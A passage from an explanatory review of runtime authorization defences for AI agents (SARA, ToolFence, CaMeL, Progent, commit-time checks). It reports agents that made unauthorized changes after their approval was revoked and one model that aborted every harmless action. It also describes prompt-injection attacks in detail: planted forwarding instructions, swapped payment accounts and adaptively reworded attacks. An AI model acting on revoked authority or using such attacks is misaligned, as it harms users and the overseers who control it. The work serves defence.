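A quota limits the number of uses, not the amount spent. Four payments of at most €5,000 cannot total more than €20,000, so a quota of four enforces the director's weekly limit, but it would also block a fifth payment of €100. Quotas also don't reset on a schedule, which is fine for a grant that ends on Friday, but a weekly limit that lasts all quarter would need another mechanism.

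The monitor's core is written in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs about them. For a new task, the proofs establish that both lists cover every action the monitor admits, that no counter exceeds its quota, and that every looked-up account came from the designated lookup. The proofs assume that the system processes one call at a time, and they do not cover the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the core. Each quota applies only to its own permission, so if two permissions cover Alder with a quota of four each, the agent can pay Alder eight times.

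The application must correctly describe what each tool does, which sources to trust and which lookup supplies an account. It must also turn the user's request into rules, and the monitor cannot supply a missing one. In the paper's own experiments, the original policy for sending a report omitted the rule that the message body must come from the step that removes private fields. When the researchers replayed recorded agent calls, the monitor admitted five that a hand-written guard refused. After they added the missing rule, the monitor rejected all five and still allowed all six legitimate orders of work.

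Widening a permission can also block actions that the old policy allowed. Suppose one permission allows a single payment to Birch and the next allows a single payment to Alder. The agent can pay Alder and then Birch. The director then widens the first permission to cover either supplier. Because the monitor charges the first matching permission that has uses left, a payment to Alder now uses up the only permission for Birch. The agent can no longer pay both in that order, but it can now pay Alder twice, which the old policy did not allow. Agenra describes the same problem with deletions and can check whether a change preserves every sequence of actions the old policy allowed. Of 51 changes written for its evaluation, it certified only the 21 that did. That result may not carry over to the changes companies actually make, and a change that preserves old work can still allow something harmful.

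In tests with live agents, attacks caused an unguarded agent based on the model Qwen to send a private report in 15 of 20 runs. Agenra reduced this to none, but so did a simpler hand-written guard. The agent completed its real task in only 5 of 20 runs, with or without a guard.

### When nobody knows whether a payment went through

Agenra counts each use against the quota before the tool runs and never restores it. Suppose the connection fails after the agent sends its fourth payment. If the monitor restored the use but the bank had accepted the order, the agent could make a fifth payment, and the total could reach €25,000. If the monitor keeps the use counted but the bank never received the order, Alder is paid late and someone has to issue a new grant. For payments, the second mistake usually does less harm. For a chat application that limits free messages, restoring the use after a failed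 message makes more sense, and one application that *Agenra* studied does so.

A less wasteful method is possible if the payment provider can confirm whether an action took effect. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) reserves the authority for an action while its outcome is uncertain. It releases the reservation, or moves it to a single replacement action, only after the provider confirms that the original had no effect and can no longer take effect. No duplicates occurred in 40 tests of cancelling and replacing an action, which used the payment company Stripe's test mode and the email service Resend. If a provider cannot give this confirmation, the reservation stays in place, and the result is as strict as Agenra's.

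### Who writes the policy

A finance director knows that payments should not exceed €5,000 but may not know that the payment tool takes amounts in cents. A rule written with the number 5,000 would then limit payments to €50. The developer knows how the tool works but has no authority to set the limit. AID-Guard therefore has a maintainer describe the operations and the user approve the particular effects and limits.

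A language model can also write the first draft. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model drafts rules on tool names and arguments from the user's task, and ordinary software checks every call against them. The model may propose changes as the agent learns more. If A(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the system accepts a new policy *P*′ automatically only if

A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*),

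meaning that *P*′ allows nothing that *P* did not. A logic solver checks this condition, and any expansion goes to an approver. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office and banking tasks while attackers plant instructions in what they read, only 6% of changes were expansions.

Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark. These tests used GPT-4o, an old model, and an approver that accepted every expansion of the policy. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, the rate fell to zero. The reduction is smaller for newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4, whose rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5% with Progent.

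*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete hand-written policies, which are easy to get wrong, and that planted instructions may cause an update to relax those policies. The approval step prevents the second problem only if the approver recognises a bad expansion. Progent's rules also have no counters, so they would allow the fifth payment to Alder. The model could lower the limit after each payment, which the system would accept as a narrowing, but the company would then depend on a language model to track the total.

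### How precise a grant can be before work stalls

AID-Guard's tests show that overly precise grants can block legitimate work. Tong and colleagues gave agents single-use grants that fixed every argument, using values from AgentDojo's reference solutions. No attack succeeded, but completed ordinary tasks fell from 41 to 20 out of 48 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 42 to 25 with Qwen3 Max. In 33 of the 38 additional failures, the agent had used a permitted function with arguments that did not match the grant. A company's payment would be blocked in the same way if the grant required the reference "Invoice 881" and the agent wrote "Inv. 881".

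Agents completed more tasks with a looser form of grant, which they could use three times, than with exact grants. In a new set of runs, DeepSeek completed 22 tasks with the looser form, compared with 12 with exact grants, and Qwen completed 26, compared with 17. No unsafe effect occurred in 864 attack runs that included all the forms tested. These results suggest fixing the arguments that can cause harm, such as the account, and leaving more freedom in the others. But the policies came from an answer key, so the experiment does not show how well people or models would write them.

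Whether the strict grants are worth their drawbacks depends on the attack. Against ordinary planted instructions, DeepSeek did as well with Spotlighting, a method that marks untrusted text in the model's input, as with the strict grants. No attack succeeded in 144 runs, and DeepSeek completed 41 of the 48 ordinary tasks. The researchers then told Qwen to carry out 44 attacks directly, to simulate an agent already under an attacker's control. AID-Guard stopped all 44, Progent 30 and Spotlighting 15. Spotlighting relies on the model to treat the marked text as untrusted, which a model under an attacker's control no longer does.

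### What a tool's name hides

A precise rule can still fail if the tool it names has broader effects than the name suggests, like the "diff" command in the Opus 5 accident. *Agenra* describes a similar case in which someone registered a tool with fewer effects than it had, and the monitor allowed a deletion that nobody had declared. Most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that even people could tell them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. When people used that knowledge to write the rules, no attacks succeeded.

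The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one remedy, ETDI, in which providers sign versioned tool definitions that declare the permissions each tool needs. A definition with a valid signature can still be false, as can an attestation in the Zero-Trust Action Hub. Before granting access to a tool, the company should run it on a copy of the system and see what changes.

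The list of tools may also be incomplete. AID-Guard checks that every known route to an effect goes through its enforcement point, but it does not search for unknown ones, such as the stray token that the PocketOS agent found.

### Where NIST's work stands

NIST has not yet published a standard for writing down the authority granted to an agent. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began work on the subject with a concept paper by Booth and colleagues in February 2026. The paper asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions are hard to predict, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to handle delegation. The standards under consideration include OAuth and its extensions, and Next Generation Access Control, which represents policies as a graph and supports delegation directly. The list omits macaroons and Cedar.

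In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which concern the security of the token more than the scope of the authority it carries. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for minimal, temporary and revocable access, and for keeping what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

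In mid-November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) The centre plans demonstrations and eventually a practice guide with worked examples. The concept paper limited the first stage to agents inside an enterprise and deferred work on external agents from untrusted sources.

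## How can a system tell whether a proposed action stays within the user's request?

A written grant sets limits in advance, but people's requests within those limits are usually less exact. When a clerk tells the accounts-payable agent to pay the invoice that Alder sent today, the agent has to take the amount and account from documents that may be forged. The agent can't do the job without using what it reads, but if anything it reads can add to its powers, anyone who can email the agent can give it orders.

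*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent has to search for the file's identifier before it can send the email, and the search result may also contain an instruction to send a copy to an outside address. Using the identifier is runtime instantiation, in which information found during the task fills in a detail of an action the user has already authorized. Sending the extra copy would be authority expansion, in which that information adds an operation, recipient or other effect the user never authorized. A filter that can only accept or reject the whole search result will either allow the extra copy or block the email the user requested.

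The paper states the distinction formally. Let *U* be the user's request, *O* something the agent has read and *c* a proposed action. Then

Induced(*c*, *O*) ⇏ Permitted(*c* | *U*, earlier legitimate steps).

The fact that *O* led the agent to propose *c* does not imply that the user permits *c*. It does not imply that *c* is forbidden either, since logging in when a website prompts for it may be a step the user wants. A violation occurs when an action is executed without permission, so the system needs evidence of permission that is independent of whatever prompted the action.

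### SARA: independent support for each action

The same paper proposes SARA, an enforcement point between the agent and its tools. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the request into a contract that lists the permitted effects and operations, their scope, and any values the user supplied. For the Alice request, the contract would cover sending the quarterly report to Alice. The contract does not list the steps, because nobody knows them all yet.

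A separate model call, the Action Probe, reads any text a tool returns, without seeing the user's request. It judges whether the text alone would prompt someone to use one of the available tools, not whether the text is malicious. For example, a line asking the reader to forward the report to Bob would do so, unlike a staff directory that contains his address. When the text would prompt a tool use, SARA records the suggested tool and address and keeps the record until the task ends. SARA also reviews every later action that has side effects.

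An action passes this review only if it has three kinds of support:

- **Goal:** the operation, target and scope are within the contract.
- **Execution chain:** anything the action depends on, such as a file found earlier, comes from steps that SARA allowed and that succeeded.
- **Arguments:** each value comes from the user's request, from one of those earlier steps, or from a default that adds no authority.

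The report's identifier passes because it came from an allowed search, but the outside address fails because nothing in the request supports it. SARA then refuses the action and returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can look for another way to finish the task.

An attacker might try to make the address look legitimate by getting it to appear again in a later result. SARA blocks this with a rule that a value first suggested by outside text gains no support from reappearing in the history. The rule could cause trouble in accounts payable, because every invoice is a request to pay. Suppose invoice 881 gives Alder's genuine account for payment, and the agent then finds the same account in the supplier file. Under a strict reading of the rule, the file can't support the account number because the invoice suggested it first. The clerk could solve this by asking the agent to pay the account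 in the supplier file, but a language model would still decide whether that request was enough.

### ToolFence: a blueprint that can grow

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) leaves more of the checking to ordinary software. It focuses especially on attacks that keep the expected tool but change an argument. For example, a user might ask an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, while a message from another source gives a different account. A list of permitted tools would allow either payment.

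ToolFence first has an isolated model compile the request into a typed blueprint. This model receives the request and reviewed descriptions of the tools, but no outside content. The blueprint consists of capabilities. Each capability specifies a tool, its effect, how often the agent may use it, and where each argument must come from. It can fix an argument to a value in the request or require that it be derived from a particular field in a particular tool's output. It can leave arguments that carry no authority to the agent.

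A monitor written as ordinary software then checks every proposed action against the blueprint. It represents the state of the task as a guarded coloured Petri net, a model in which tokens carrying data move between places when certain conditions hold. Permissions and tool outputs occupy separate places, and a tool output can never become a permission. In the paper's example, the user authorized one payment of $100 to BillPay. The monitor allows that payment once and blocks a $100 payment to Mallory, even though Mallory's name appears in the data the agent has read.

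The blueprint may omit a step that the task requires. For example, a user may ask the agent to answer an email with a file from a cloud drive, when the blueprint covers sending the email but not searching the drive. The monitor blocks the search and records the exact proposal. A second isolated model, the judge, then decides whether the user's request requires the search. If the judge approves, ToolFence adds a capability limited to the task, and the agent must propose the search again so that the monitor can check it. ToolFence can reuse the pattern of an approved capability in later sessions, but not the account numbers or other values.

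### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) fixes the sequence of actions before the agent reads any untrusted data. As Li, Cao and Xiao describe it, a privileged model plans from the user's request alone, while a quarantined model processes outside content. An interpreter runs the plan and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it.

A simplified plan for the Alice request might be:

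```
report = find_file("quarterly report")
send_email(to=alice, attachment=report)
```

The quarantined model could help pick the right report from the search results, but it cannot add a second "send_email" line. A request for an extra copy is still treated as data, however persuasive it is. The interpreter can also apply policies to the tags, for example by checking that Alice is allowed to read the report before the email goes out.

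*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven defences and credits CaMeL with provable protection against both injected commands and forbidden data flows. But CaMeL's plan cannot easily adapt. If the drive requires the agent to confirm its identity with a code sent by email, a plan without that step will fail.

### Context-to-Execution Integrity: evidence for every field

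*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) requires separate evidence for each field of an action that carries authority. In the paper's example, a coding agent reads the log of a failed test. The log may identify the file to repair, but it must not be able to mark the repair as approved. Trusted code can check the file path and issue a typed release, which lets that value fill only the file-path field. The agent can also quote the log in a comment as "opaque data", which carries no authority. If a program that can cause side effects later reads the comment, the text still counts as untrusted.

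With *W* for text an attacker may have written, *X* for a protected field and *D* for a typed release for that field, the rule is

*W* ↛ *X* unless *W* → *D* → *X*.

Before running an action, the system checks whether its fields are correct, whether its effect is the intended one (for a patch, exactly which files would change), and whether the action is allowed. A payment for invoice 881 could have the right supplier, account and amount even though the agent had no authority to pay a second time. The evidence for all these checks must refer to the same standardised description of the action, and this requirement is a form of effect binding.

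Santos-Grueiro shows why checking an action's format does not replace these checks. In 192 test cases, a system that checked only format executed unauthorized actions every time, while Context-to-Execution Integrity executed none. In a separate test, four open models wrote 240 actions containing 45 unauthorized field values and 16 calls that should not have been made. The gate stopped all of them.

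In 400 tasks with coding agents, no unauthorized field, effect or call reached execution, but the agents safely completed only 231 tasks. Of the other 169, the system could not parse the model's output in 73, the effect had no authorization in 61, and an authorized action ran without solving the task in 35. Santos-Grueiro also observed no unauthorized execution in the protected runs on AgentDojo. Agents safely completed 199 of 720 episodes there, but that total combines six test conditions, so it is not a completion rate for this defence.

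### What software enforces and what a model reads

These systems combine rules that software applies the same way every time with judgments about what a text means. Their guarantees cover only the rules:

| System | Enforced by ordinary software | Dependent on a model's reading or on trusted policy |
|---|---|---|
| SARA | Every action passes through the runtime, and recorded suggestions persist until the task ends. | Models write the contract, spot suggested actions and review the support for an action. |
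| ToolFence | Arguments, sources, workflow stage and number of uses must match a capability. | One model writes the blueprint, and another approves additions. |
| CaMeL | Outside text cannot change the plan, and data flows must obey the policies. | A model writes the plan, another extracts values, and somebody must write correct policies. |
| Context-to-Execution Integrity | Field, effect and call must all have evidence for the same action. | People must classify the fields correctly and write sound validators. |

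SARA depends most on models' judgment, and its paper states that it is not a formal security guarantee. Context-to-Execution Integrity depends least on that judgment when deciding whether to run an action, but it needs more preparation. Santos-Grueiro's audit of 24 kinds of operation with 149 fields initially found 18 problems in the policies, nine of them severe. The problems included releases with no stated destination and approvals written in ordinary prose. A gate would have enforced these mistakes as reliably as the correct rules. All four systems assume that the agent has no other route to its tools.

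### What AgentDojo and AgentDyn contain

AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test Progent and AID-Guard, simulates banking, Slack, travel and office work. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and software checks the environment's final state to see whether either was achieved. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, which take about 3.5 steps on average. Only six require the agent to change its plan after reading something, so a defence can do well by making the agent follow its first plan.

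AgentDyn was designed to remove this advantage. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, daily life and GitHub, a site for sharing code, and each takes about seven steps across three applications. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a page telling the agent to log in first. A defence that discards all outside instructions will therefore block legitimate work. Combining the tasks with attackers' goals gives 560 security tests.

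### Results for SARA

The SARA researchers tested two small, older models, each against four fixed wordings of the attacks. The first figure in each cell is the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the second is the attack success rate:

| Benchmark and model | No defence | CaMeL | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 72.5% / 15.79% | 40.9% / 0.11% | 66.7% / 0.06% |
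| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% / 33.28% | 71.7% / 0.28% | 81.2% / 0.62% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 65.0% / 16.07% | 25.3% / 0.12% | 56.0% / 0.17% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.0% / 30.91% | 49.4% / 0.21% | 67.1% / 0.63% |

SARA kept attack success to at most 0.63% in these four settings, or about 33 of 5,202 attacks. CaMeL stopped slightly more attacks in three of the settings but completed far fewer tasks. Across all the models tested, the highest attack success rate with SARA was 1.75%, for Llama 3.1-8B on AgentDyn.

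AIRGuard, which also starts from the rule that outside content cannot authorize a side effect, let 13% to 27% of attacks through in the same tests. A system can therefore start from a sound principle and still fail by misjudging particular actions. However, SARA's own developers ran these tests on a competing system, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

In tests with GPT-4o-mini that removed one part of SARA at a time, attack success rose to 3.37% on AgentDojo and 3.02% on AgentDyn without the record of suggested actions. Without the final check on arguments, it rose to 2.49% and 2.73%. Removing the history of successful steps did not let more attacks through, but the agent completed 10 to 13 percentage points fewer tasks under attack. That history lets SARA accept a file identifier the user could not have known.

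During attacks, the models processed 1.91 times as much text with SARA as without a defense on AgentDojo, and 2.21 times as much on AgentDyn. The extra text came partly from the reviews and partly from agents replanning after a refusal.

The results for CaMeL on AgentDyn conflict. Li, Wen and colleagues report that it completed none of their tasks with any of four models, whereas it completed 25% and 49% with two other models in the SARA evaluation. That evaluation used 141 ordinary tasks under the AgentDyn name, compared with the original 60, and the additional tasks may need less replanning. Different implementations of CaMeL could also explain the gap. Both papers report that CaMeL fails to complete many legitimate tasks in changing environments, but how many is uncertain.

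### Results for ToolFence

Li, Cao and Xiao report that no AgentDojo attack succeeded against ToolFence with any of four models. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero, and the agent still completed 64.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 66.3%. CaMeL also stopped every attack, but with it the agent completed 43.1% of the tasks. In a sample of 200 cases, the average time was 6.3 seconds for an undefended agent, 10.3 with ToolFence and 81.7 with CaMeL.

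ToolFence did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark of long attacks in which the harmful step becomes possible only after several legitimate ones. Attack success was 29.4% with Qwen3-max and 38.3% with Llama 3.3-70B, compared with 76.3% and 82.1% without a defence. These were still the lowest rates of any defence tested. An attacker could make a harmful action look like a necessary part of the task by spreading misleading information over several records, and the judge sometimes approved overly broad permissions.

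In another experiment, using Llama 3.3-70B on the ASB benchmark, ToolFence's deterministic checks provided most of the protection, while the judge helped the agent complete more tasks. The full system let 5.1% of attacks succeed. Removing its checks on arguments raised that rate to 24.0%. Removing the judge's additions to the blueprint left the rate almost unchanged at 4.8%, but reduced task completion under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%. Having a model judge every action instead was slower and let 7.0% of attacks succeed.

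### Why a low rate against fixed attacks is not a guarantee

A fixed benchmark tests a defence against attacks written in advance, but real attackers can reword an attack that fails. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that automates this rewording. A language model revises the planted text over six rounds. It is told whether earlier versions worked, but not which defence it faces.

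With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, a filter called PIGuard stopped every standard AgentDojo attack, but 28.0% of the revised attacks succeeded. DRIFT limits an agent's actions but also uses a model to spot conflicting instructions, and the revised attacks raised the success rate against it from 2.6% to 6.4%. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall. Ma and colleagues explain that rewording an attack does not change where the data came from, so it cannot get around CaMeL's tracking as long as the policies are correct.

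They did not test SARA or ToolFence. Rewording an attack would not defeat SARA's deterministic record-keeping, but an attacker could look for text that the Action Probe fails to recognise as a suggestion, or that misleads the later review. The 0.63% figure does not measure how often that would work. The attacks in ToolFence's AgentLAB test were refined in advance but did not adapt to ToolFence while it was running.

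A low attack success rate may also reflect the agent's model more than the defence. The standard attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so a defence could hardly lower the rate further. Li, Wen and colleagues suspect that many newer models have been trained on common attack templates, and they acknowledge that AgentDyn's attacks are relatively weak against the latest models.

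### When a language model is the judge

SARA and ToolFence both isolate their judges from some untrusted text, which makes the judges harder to manipulate directly. But a judge still needs information about the proposed action, and an attacker may have influenced the action's arguments or made the action seem necessary. ToolFence's monitor then enforces any permission the judge approves, even one that is too broad.

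Qu and colleagues raise a different problem, which occurs even when an agent takes only permitted actions. A paper under review may contain praise for itself that leads an agent to give it a higher score. No command has been injected, and submitting a score is what the user asked for. They define the missing property, judgment integrity, as

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*),

where *J* is the agent's decision, *q* the user's request, *d* the material it must read, and *δ* added text that should make no difference to the answer. CaMeL does not provide this property. Neither would a perfect authorization check, since an authorized decision can still be wrong. If the clerk asks the agent to choose the better of two suppliers' offers, a boastful offer could win without any unauthorized action.

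### When the request leaves too much open

SARA, ToolFence and CaMeL treat the user's request as the source of authority, so they work best when the request is precise. Ma and colleagues sort AgentDojo's tasks into three groups. A fully specified request gives the action and all its details, such as a change to a stated address. A "param-open" request names the action, but the agent must get details from a document, such as when it is asked to pay the bill in a certain file. With an "action-open" request, the agent must get even the action from outside content, such as when it is asked to do everything on an online to-do list.

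Standard attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of tests on action-open tasks, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two groups. PIGuard had the same weakness against the revised attacks, which succeeded in 54.2% of tests on action-open tasks and 17.3% on fully specified ones. When a user asks the agent to follow a list, a malicious entry can look like any other item.

Three systems that limit agents' actions, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept attack success at or below 11% in every group. For many action-open tasks, Progent and DRIFT did so by allowing only read-only tools. This is safe, but it may also block a payment that the user put on the list.

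A user may delegate a decision to a document. Qu and colleagues hold that if a user tells an agent to follow a recipe, the recipe's steps are authorized within the delegated scope. That seems right, but somebody has to determine the scope. A recipe can reasonably lead an agent to order flour, but not to change the user's bank password. SARA's threat model covers requests that still limit the effect when a document supplies the details. It excludes requests to carry out whatever a document says.

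Even a precise request may contain an attacker's instructions. In one AgentDojo task, the user's own request presents the attacker's account as a new landlord's. ToolFence wrongly approved five of 285 unauthorized proposals in a test, and Li, Cao and Xiao traced all five to this task. The account number came from the user, as the blueprint required, and no check of its origin could show that somebody had deceived the user. If the clerk believed a false message about Alder's new bank account, the clerk would give the agent the same kind of request.

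A genuine request also does not show that the user had the right to make it. A clerk who may only prepare payments cannot authorize one by asking an agent to send it. The enforcement point should therefore check the action against both the clerk's request and the finance director's written grant. That way, the director's limits still apply if the clerk tells the agent to do whatever Alder's email asks.

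## How is authority checked at the moment an action takes effect?

Checking a payment against the clerk's request and the director's grant is insufficient if done too early. Complete mediation already requires a new check after a company suspends a supplier, but the gap between the check and the payment can be as short as the two minutes the agent spends filling in the payment order for invoice 881.

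Banks guard against time-of-check to time-of-use errors by cancelling an approval if the payment details change. This does not help if the permission is revoked while the details stay the same. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) describes an agent that prepares a software release just before someone revokes the only approval for it. The service confirms that the files are still the version the agent prepared and publishes them against the owner's wishes.

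An approval can also fail to cover an action when nothing has changed. An approval for ticket 42 doesn't cover a request that changes ticket 99, even if the approval is genuine and current.

### Five kinds of evidence for one action

Santos-Grueiro's proposal, commit-time authorization, requires at least one complete and current justification for the exact action at the moment the executor makes it permanent. A justification has up to five parts, which often come from different services. For invoice 881 they could be:

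| Evidence | What it has to establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone entitled to do so has permitted this exact action, and the permission is still in force. | The director's approval of the payment |
| Premise | The facts behind the approval have not changed. | Alder's supplier record is still at version 7. |
| Dependency | Every step the action had to wait for is complete. | The warehouse has confirmed the delivery. |
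| Binding | The request at the executor is the action the grant names. | The supplier, account, amount and invoice number all match. |
| Eligibility | The run that is making the request may still act. | Nobody has cancelled this run of the agent. |

A justification must always include the grant and the binding, and the company's policy sets which other parts an action needs. Each part is a signed claim from the service responsible for that fact, much like the attestations in the Zero-Trust Action Hub. The agent may refer to a justification but cannot write or alter its claims.

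Let *x* be the current state of the systems together with the exact action, and let *J* be one justification. Then

Valid(*x*, *J*) = Shape ∧ Trusted ∧ Coherent ∧ Live ∧ Current ∧ Ready ∧ Bound ∧ Eligible.

The last five conditions correspond to the rows of the table. Shape means that every required claim is there exactly once, and Trusted means that each claim comes from an issuer the policy accepts for that kind of fact. Coherent means that every claim names the same justification, *J*. If *C* is the set of justifications available, the executor may act only if

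∃*J* ∈ *C*: Valid(*x*, *J*).

An action needs only one valid justification. If two managers approved a payment and one withdraws approval, the other's approval still authorizes the payment, provided the rest of the evidence for it is current.

### Approval 3 and version 8

Santos-Grueiro uses a ticket example to show what happens without the Coherent condition. Someone gives approval 3 for a change to a ticket at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8. Someone gives approval 4 for the change at version 8 and later revokes that approval, but nobody revokes approval 3.

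| Justification | Is the permission in force? | Version it was given for | Does it authorize the change now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | 7 | No, because the ticket has changed |
| Approval 4 | No | 8 | No, because someone revoked it |
| Approval 3's permission with approval 4's version | Yes | 8 | No, because the claims name different approvals |

A program that checks each fact separately would allow the change, because it would find a live permission and a claim that names the current version, both genuine. But nobody who saw version 8 still approves of the change.

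The same mistake could cost the company money. Suppose the director approves a payment to Alder while the supplier file lists the old bank account. Someone then changes the account, and the director approves the payment again but withdraws that second approval after a phone call to Alder. If the approvals name only the supplier and the amount, a system that checks the approval and the file separately could accept the forgotten first approval, read the new account from the file, and send the money to the account the director had just rejected.

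### Making the check and the effect one step

Checking authority immediately before the payment leaves less time for approval to change, but the director can still withdraw it between the check and the payment. The executor therefore has to check authority and make the change in one indivisible step. If one service holds both the approvals and the data, it can lock them, check the approval, write the change and then unlock them. A revocation then takes effect either before the check, which stops the change, or after the write, too late to stop it.

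Santos-Grueiro compared several arrangements in which one service held the approval and another held the ticket. Five models produced 300 requests in all, and every arrangement gave the same result each time:

| Last check before the write | Approval lost before the check | Approval lost after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Is the ticket still at the same version? | Unauthorized change | Unauthorized change |
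| The client reads the approval and ticket again | Stopped | Unauthorized change |
| A separate step reads both again before the write | Stopped | Unauthorized change |
| The ticket service uses up a reservation as it writes | Stopped | Stopped |

The reservation in the last row is a single-use grant for one exact change, and it expires after a set time. The approval service issues it only if the approval is still valid, and the ticket service uses it up in the same step as the write. A smaller gap remains because revoking the approval does not cancel a reservation already issued. In one scripted test, a reservation was issued at tick 10 of a simulated clock, expiring at tick 12. After a revocation at tick 11, the ticket service would still accept the reservation until tick 12.

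A shorter reservation lifetime reduces this risk but makes more legitimate changes fail. When sixteen workers shared one program on a desktop computer, almost no reservations with a 100-millisecond lifetime reached the ticket service in time. When each worker had its own program on cloud machines, about 96% arrived in time.

### Seventeen faults in released products

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories about faults of this kind in three agent software products. The vendors have since fixed all of them. In twelve, the approval did not cover what the product did, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. Typical cases were a command with arguments the approver had not seen, and an approval for one machine or folder that also worked for another. In the other five, the approval still worked after something had changed, for example the contents of an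 approved script or the company's own policy.

Thirteen of the advisories concern a single product, so they are weak evidence of how common these faults are. None of them involved combining two approvals, which has so far happened only in constructed tests. In the larger group of twelve, rechecking for changes would not have helped, because the approval was too loosely tied to the action from the start.

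### What agents do when their authority changes

A careful agent might notice that it has lost its authority and stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 tasks on local services. The instructions told the agent to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner of one of those facts changed it. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorized change and nothing outside the model stopped it:

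| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safeguards refused some of the requests, so its results come from a selected subset of runs.

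Without a signal, some of these failures were unavoidable because the agent could not find out that someone had withdrawn an approval. But in 14 of each model's 36 runs, the agent could have discovered the withdrawal with its ordinary reading tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorized change in 8 of those 14. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the withdrawal in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12.

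Notices worked well for the three stronger models, so a company should send them, but they can arrive too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model had requested the final change together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it.

Warnings can also make a model too cautious. In a separate test, models saw the result of a validity check and then had to either commit the action or abort it. GPT-5.6 Sol committed 4 of 215 flagged actions, but it also aborted all 54 harmless ones, saying it needed a recheck, which the test did not allow. Qwen committed 207 of the flagged actions.

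Ordinary benchmarks do not detect these failures. Santos-Grueiro added a permission to three tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work, and revoked it just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models still made the change in every run, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

### Publishing code after a revocation

In another experiment, agents used OpenHands, an open-source system for coding agents, to fix two historical bugs, test the fix and publish it. In some runs, the release owner silently revoked permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet each had four such runs. When the publishing service checked only that the code was unchanged, it published all 12 releases despite the revocation. All 12 had passed the tests.

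When the service also checked the permission as it published, it blocked every revoked release and allowed all 12 releases in the runs without a revocation. After the block, the agents published to a separately approved staging area in 11 runs and stopped in the other. The release instructions named staging as the fallback, so the result does not show that agents would find a permitted alternative on their own. The two smaller models rarely got as far as publishing, even when their approval was valid.

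The zero for the protected service is unsurprising, since the service and the software that judged the results applied the same rule. The experiment does show that the check did not block authorized releases and that a task can continue after a refusal.

### Twenty-eight writes after approval

LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves its request. Santos-Grueiro found that it then runs the approved request without checking whether the facts changed during the pause. In 23 runs with five models, a ticket changed or an approver's decision lost its basis while the agent was paused. LangChain carried out all 28 resulting writes without authority. In matching runs with an added check, the software refused all 28.

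The model had no turn between the change and the execution, so a better model would not have helped. After a refusal, the model got another turn. In all 20 such runs by the four larger models, the agent first read the current state. The later writes included 19 authorized ones and no unauthorized ones.

The added check was sometimes stricter than people would want. It tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so even an edit to an unrelated field cancelled the approval. It also refused the second of two changes approved together at version 7, because the first change moved the ticket to version 8, though the approver probably wanted both. In other tests, tying approvals only to the relevant facts avoided nine unnecessary refusals, but someone has to identify those facts correctly.

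Delay is a smaller problem. CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's software for choosing a valid justification, added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the first check compared with a simpler authorizer that enforced the same policy. The whole process, including the reservation and the write, took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Simultaneous changes to the same record are harder to handle. When sixteen workers tried to change one ticket at once, one succeeded and the other fifteen had to start again, because the first write made their approvals out of date.

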